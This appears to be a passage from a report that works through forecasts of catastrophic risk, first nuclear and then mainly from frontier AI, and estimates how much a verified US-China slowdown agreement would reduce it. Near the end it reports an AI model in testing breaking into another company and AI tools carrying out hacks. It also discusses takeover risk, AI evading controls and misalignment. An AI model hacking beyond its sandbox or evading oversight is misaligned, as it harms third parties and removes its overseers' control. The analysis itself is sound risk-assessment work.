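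Events over the next few years could narrow the gap, but probably not close it. The event before 2030 that worried participants most, allowing for both its likelihood and its effect, was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The median expert gave it a 25% chance and would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 2.3 if it happened. The superforecasters' figures were 19% and 1.9. These answers imply what each group should think if 2030 arrives without an invasion:

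| Group | Forecast in 2024 | If China invades | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 11.5% | 2.8% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

The ratio between the groups' forecasts would fall from five to about 3.6 without an invasion, and rise to about six with one. A war between Russia and the United States is a less useful test. If none occurs by 2030, the experts' forecast should fall only to about 4.4%, because they already thought such a war unlikely. All these figures are approximate because they combine medians.

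Even in 2045, it may be unclear which group's median was more accurate. If no catastrophe has happened by then, an observer who started out thinking the two medians equally credible should raise their confidence in the superforecasters' figure only from 50% to 51%. A catastrophe would raise their confidence in the experts' figure to 83%.

When Williams and colleagues asked experts and forecasters which of six measures most deserved the $500 million, the two groups' average rankings were the same, with the crisis network first and failsafe reviews second. A foundation that has already decided to spend the money on one of the six would therefore get the same advice from either group. Their disagreement would matter to a government deciding whether to spend it on nuclear risk or on something else, because the experts' estimate of the benefit from funding the network is about ten times larger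 than the forecasters'.

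## A worked estimate for advanced AI

Suppose that in December 2026 a foundation wants to know how much a US-China agreement to limit frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, would reduce the risk of catastrophe. It defines the catastrophe as an event in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050. It defines the effort as an agreement whose limits each side can check, and counts it as adopted if both governments sign before 2029. The foundation then needs a baseline risk, an adoption probability and a relative risk reduction.

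### The risk

The LEAP survey of May and June 2026 asked about almost exactly this catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute counted any AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these chances:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

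In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

These figures already allow for much of what people would do about the danger. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before the death toll reached a tenth of humanity, so their answers already include the effect of ordinary regulation. But assuming rapid progress largely rules out a slowdown, because an agreement that took effect before 2029 would probably keep AI from reaching the rapid scenario by 2030. The 5% for 2050 can therefore serve as the baseline for a slowdown, provided that progress would otherwise be rapid.

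The foundation uses 5% because forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress so far. If it thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, the average would be 3%, leaving less risk for an agreement to remove.

An agreement on AI would not remove other dangers. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share thought the other dangers were substantial on their own.

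Several people who work on AI give much higher figures. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving counts human actions among the things that will decide the outcome.

Nikola Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. In an open letter on 26 November 2026, Jurkovic compared humanity's chance of being destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030 to a coin toss, "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown". Jurkovic has acknowledged seeing higher risks than many peers do (Faisal, 2026, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*).

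Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had earlier put the risk at 10–20% over the next 30 years, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%.

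| Person | Event | Deadline | Chance | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | Everyone dies | None stated | About 50% | All-things-considered |
| Jurkovic | AI destroys or disempowers humanity | End of 2030 | About 50% | Baseline for a slowdown |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | Unclear |
| Hinton | AI ends humanity | 30 years | 10–20% | Unclear |
| Amodei | Civilisation-scale catastrophe | None stated | 10–25% | Unclear |

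Irving's and Jurkovic's figures look the same but imply different things. If Jurkovic thought a slowdown had a 20% chance of happening and would remove all the risk, Jurkovic's all-things-considered figure would be 40%.

Jurkovic's estimate is also fifty times the median expert's 1% for 2030 under rapid progress. Part of the gap comes from the wording, because AI could disempower humanity without killing a tenth of it. But the 1% assumes rapid progress, the dangerous case, while Jurkovic's figure covers every pace of progress and so should be lower. Most of the gap is therefore probably real disagreement.

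Irving does not claim that the 50% is precise. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* quotes Irving's explanation that it began as a range of 10% to 90%. Irving felt unable to choose a point within that range and decided it was most honest to take the middle. The 50% therefore mostly reflects how little anyone knows. Irving expects the main disagreements about AI to last until it is too late to change course, and wants to pause development now. Even 10%, the bottom of the range, is twice the foundation's baseline.

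### What exists so far

No agreement between the United States and China limits frontier AI, but companies and governments have taken steps that bear on the chance of one. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. According to CBS News, the signers asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Governments would still have to decide whether to use those tools to slow down.

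In September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the industry's attitude to risk, Amodei published an essay calling on companies and governments to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed. But The Business Times also reports that nine of the 12 leading companies had set thresholds for when a model required caution, then moved them as competition grew.

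Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that companies could not revise on their own. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

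Some evaluators already have inside access to AI companies. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. These arrangements make it easier to discover a problem, but the evaluators can't stop a company from training a model.

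On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. As described so far, the compact includes no limit on training, so the foundation would not count it as adoption even if every G20 member signed.

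The American position is mixed. President Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails if they left the United States well placed against China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes strong AI legislation more likely, but a bill would normally need Trump's signature.

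Talks about AI risk are a possible starting point for Washington and Beijing. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses former American official Chris McGuire's proposal that the talks aim for some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The paper objects that this would treat a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation. If the two governments share that view, they could hold useful talks for years without reaching an agreement that meets the foundation's definition.

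### Two proposals for a slowdown

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They think a halt is the only acceptable response to the risk of AI systems escaping human control. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the halt, possibly for decades, until developers could build superintelligence safely.

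The treaty limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |

The upper limit is strict enough that no company could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as many operations to train as the limit allows. People could still use existing models.

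To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and put inspectors in data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored site; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because better methods can make AI more capable without larger training runs, the treaty would also prohibit some research, and governments would look for violations through interviews and whistleblowers.

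Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months if China did not join, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. The coalition would therefore have to bring in or restrain every other country capable of developing advanced AI. They list serious drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information and some risk of authoritarian misuse. They also concede that the political will does not yet exist.

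A second proposal would slow AI development but not stop it for as long. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries scale up slowly and openly under a verified agreement. *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six writers, told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right course to an audience that will probably not listen.

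Verification in Plan A also depends on chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the two countries would take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side could audit. The planners think the countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead.

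The same essay gives reasons why such a deal could not last forever. Relations might break down, as they did before New START expired. Chips and methods would also keep improving until someone could train a dangerous system on a few scattered machines that inspectors would never find. An estimate for 2050 has to allow for both risks, since an agreement signed in 2028 would need to hold for 22 years or achieve its purpose sooner.

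### The chance of adoption

The forecasts of adoption differ a great deal, mostly because they describe different events.

In June 2026, forecasters on the platform Metaculus put the chance of a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 at 9%. An earlier Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), would also count a treaty that only monitors AI development. A small betting market on Manifold, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, counts only a halt with serious enforcement. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the odds that five of Plan A's writers gave to their own proposal.

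| What would count | Deadline | Chance | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US, UK or EU restricts a model's first release | 2030 | 50% | June 2026 |
| The US and China agree to limit frontier AI | Before 2029 | 9% | June 2026 |
| The US and China join a treaty that controls or monitors AI | 2030 | 19% | July 2025 |
| The same | 2040 | 40% | July 2025 |
| Governments agree an enforced moratorium | End of 2033 | 23% | March 2026 |
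| Governments carry out Plan A | None stated | 3–15% | July 2026 |

The LEAP panel's 50% is a poor substitute for the 9% because a single government could meet the LEAP condition by delaying one model for a few weeks, without any agreement with China. The 50% shows that experts expect governments to intervene, which is necessary for a treaty but far from sufficient.

*Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, from Faster, Please!, gives several reasons to expect little from governments, including the record of attempts to regulate social media, the economic rewards of AI, political division in Washington and competition with China. But the writer, who supports fast AI progress, also thought in July that prediction markets might be pointing to a slowdown.

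All of these forecasts came before Amodei's September essay, the American elections and Trump's remarks in November. Those events point in different directions, so the foundation keeps the 9%. Anything from about 5% to 15% would be reasonable, but 40% makes sense only for a much looser treaty or a much later deadline.

### How much risk an agreement would remove

The largest recent survey on the effect of precautions is MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

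They did this twice. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts. These are the average chances of catastrophic harm for five of the risks, with relative reductions calculated from them:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
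|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five were still above 10%, including environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%. All 24 stayed above 5%. The categories overlap, so adding their percentages would count some catastrophes several times.

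The panel defined catastrophe much more broadly than the foundation did. According to MIT, the panel's definition included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. This probably explains much of why the panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, while the median LEAP expert gave AI at most 1%. The figures also differ because the panel's are averages, which a few high answers can raise, and because the panel's members specialise in AI risk.

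The relative reductions are more useful to the foundation, but they are still rough. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined different measures. The researchers also did not ask which measures would work. Most importantly, a precaution that prevents half of all $100 billion accidents might prevent a much smaller share of the events that could kill 800 million people, because ordinary safety rules are probably less effective against a system that is trying to evade them.

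In the LEAP results, the risk by 2050 is 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. That 80% difference doesn't measure how much risk a policy of slowing AI down would remove, because the experts were estimating how dangerous the world would be if they learned that progress had been slow. Learning this would most likely mean that the technology had turned out to be hard, in which case nobody could build a dangerous system even if they wanted to. If governments had to slow progress by agreement, the chips and much of the knowledge would still exist, and people would still be tempted to cheat.

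Suppose the agreement has a 60% chance of holding. If it holds, the risk by 2050 is 1%, as in the slow scenario. If it collapses, rivals hurry to catch up and the risk is 6%, slightly higher than with no agreement. The residual risk is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3%, a relative reduction of 40%. The reduction could be larger if researchers used the extra time well. Both optimists and pessimists on the LEAP panel thought that fast progress is dangerous partly because it leaves society less time to adapt, and a deliberate slowdown would also give society more time.

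Plan A's writers have estimated the effect of a slowdown itself. Hamamoto gives figures by one of them, Eli Lifland, for the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with the wrong goals if the United States attempted each of several plans from early 2029. Subtracting those from 100% gives the risk of a takeover:

| American plan | Risk of takeover | Writers' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown with China (Plan A) | 28% | 3–15% |
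| Sabotage China's programme and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| Slow down through domestic regulation | 55% | 8–25% |
| The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 75% | 25–50% |

Plan A lowers the risk by 63% compared with a race, but a race is only one of the possible alternatives. The average risk across the other four plans, weighting each by the middle of its range of odds, is about 65%. Compared with that average, Plan A lowers the risk by 57%.

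Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but more in the conclusion that Plan A is substantially better than the alternatives in the table. People who spent a year designing a plan may also overrate it. Someone who puts the total risk at 5% may think that much of it comes from terrorists or secret projects, which a slowdown would affect less than open competition between large companies.

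The foundation settles on 40%. This is close to the Delphi panel's figures and below Lifland's, and it allows for a substantial chance that the agreement collapses. Anything from 20% to 60% would be defensible.

### Combining the figures

If an agreement between the two governments would cut the 5% baseline risk by 40%, the residual risk with an agreement is 3%. With a 9% chance that they sign, the overall risk is 0.09 × 3% + 0.91 × 5% = 4.82%, which is 0.18 percentage points below the baseline. A campaign that raised the chance of signing from 9% to 14% would lower the risk by another 0.1 points. Since the catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, the campaign would save at least 800,000 lives in expectation.

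The result depends heavily on the inputs. Each cell below gives the percentage points of risk averted, which is the baseline risk multiplied by the adoption probability and the relative reduction.

| Baseline risk | 10% adoption, 20% reduction | 10% adoption, 60% reduction | 40% adoption, 20% reduction | 40% adoption, 60% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
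| 50% | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The largest estimate is 120 times the smallest. The baseline accounts for a factor of ten, adoption for a factor of four and the reduction for a factor of three, so the estimated value of an agreement depends most on the baseline.

The baseline risk matters much less to someone choosing between two agreements on the same danger, because it multiplies both. A strict agreement with a 10% chance of adoption and a 60% reduction averts 6% of the baseline risk. A weak one with a 40% chance and a 20% reduction averts 8%. These combinations are more likely, since governments are more willing to sign a treaty that requires little of them. The cells that pair 40% adoption with a 60% reduction describe a strict treaty that is also popular, and nothing in the current forecasts supports that.

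Domestic regulation compares well with Plan A for the same reason. In Lifland's figures, it lowers the risk of takeover by 20 points compared with a race, while Plan A lowers it by 47. But domestic regulation is nearly twice as likely to happen, using the middle of the writers' odds. Multiplying each reduction by its odds gives an expected reduction of 3.3 points for domestic regulation and 4.2 for Plan A. A funder who could raise the odds of regulation more cheaply than those of Plan A might do more good by funding regulation.

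The foundation can average several baselines. If it gives 70% weight to a baseline of 5%, 20% weight to 20% and 10% weight to 50%, the average is 12.5%. The agreement then averts 0.45 percentage points, two and a half times the earlier figure. Two-fifths of that reduction comes from the 50% baseline, which the foundation thinks has only a 10% chance of being right. The weight given to the most worried people's estimates can therefore matter more than any detail of the treaty.

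Before relying on any of these results, the foundation should check them for double counting and mismatched definitions:

- **One catastrophe and one date.** The Delphi panel's 21.5% includes financial losses with no deaths, so it can't replace the 5%. Jurkovic's 50% has a deadline 20 years earlier than the foundation's.
- **Responses already in the risk figure.** Irving's 50% allows for whatever people will do. If that includes a 40% chance of an agreement that cuts the risk by 60%, the baseline behind it is about 66%.
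- **The same agreement throughout.** The 40% forecast for any treaty that monitors AI does not belong with an estimate of what a strict halt would achieve.
- **Collapse counted once.** The 40% reduction already includes the chance that the agreement breaks down, so the foundation should not lower the adoption probability for that as well.
- **Overlapping measures.** Evaluators inside laboratories are part of Amodei's proposals and already work at two companies. Adding their effect to that of the legislation would count some of it twice.
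- **Inputs that move together.** Suppose the baseline is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, and governments have a 5% chance of signing in the safer case and 25% in the more dangerous one. With a 40% reduction the agreement averts 1.02 points, but multiplying the averages gives only 0.66.

### What a quiet year would show

Suppose 2027 ends without a catastrophe. Whether that is good news about safeguards depends on whether AI systems were capable of causing one.

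In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It also judged Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. METR's conclusion is compatible with Jurkovic's warning, since models in 2030 may be able to cause a catastrophe even if those in 2026 are too weak to.

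A year without a catastrophe is then only weak evidence about how good the safeguards are. Suppose there is a 20% chance that this year's models could cause a catastrophe. If they could, the chance that they do is 1% with good safeguards and 10% with poor ones. An observer who initially thinks good and poor safeguards are equally likely would put the year's risk at 1.1%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99.8% with good safeguards and 98% with poor ones, so after such a year the observer's confidence that the safeguards are good should rise only from 50% to 50.5%.

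Now suppose that the next year's models are three times as likely to be capable of it. The risk for that year is 3.3%, triple the previous year's, and the observer has learned almost nothing about the safeguards from a year without disaster.

Smaller failures are much more informative. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged hacks by their own AI tools, according to CBS News. If such an incident had a 20% chance with good safeguards and a 60% chance with poor ones, one incident should lower the observer's confidence that the safeguards are good from 50% to 25%. The risk for the more dangerous year would then be about 4.7%.

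The foundation can decide in advance which events should change each of its inputs:

| Input | Raise it if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | AI systems take over most AI research, or evade controls in ordinary use | Evaluators find that safeguards hold on models that could do great damage |
| Adoption probability | The US and China begin negotiating limits on training, or admit each other's inspectors to a data centre | Either government rules out inspections |
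| Relative risk reduction | A trial traces nearly all the chips in a country and detects forbidden training | A few dozen chips become enough to train a dangerous system |

Some of this evidence could arrive soon. The UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to Faisal, and Britain will seek support for its compact that year. A Chinese or American offer to accept inspections should change the 9% estimate a great deal, but a joint statement of principles should barely change it.

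A serious accident would probably raise two of the inputs. Suppose an accident doubled the baseline risk to 10% and frightened governments enough to raise the adoption probability to 25%. The agreement would then avert 1 percentage point of risk instead of 0.18, but the overall risk would still rise from 4.8% to 9%.
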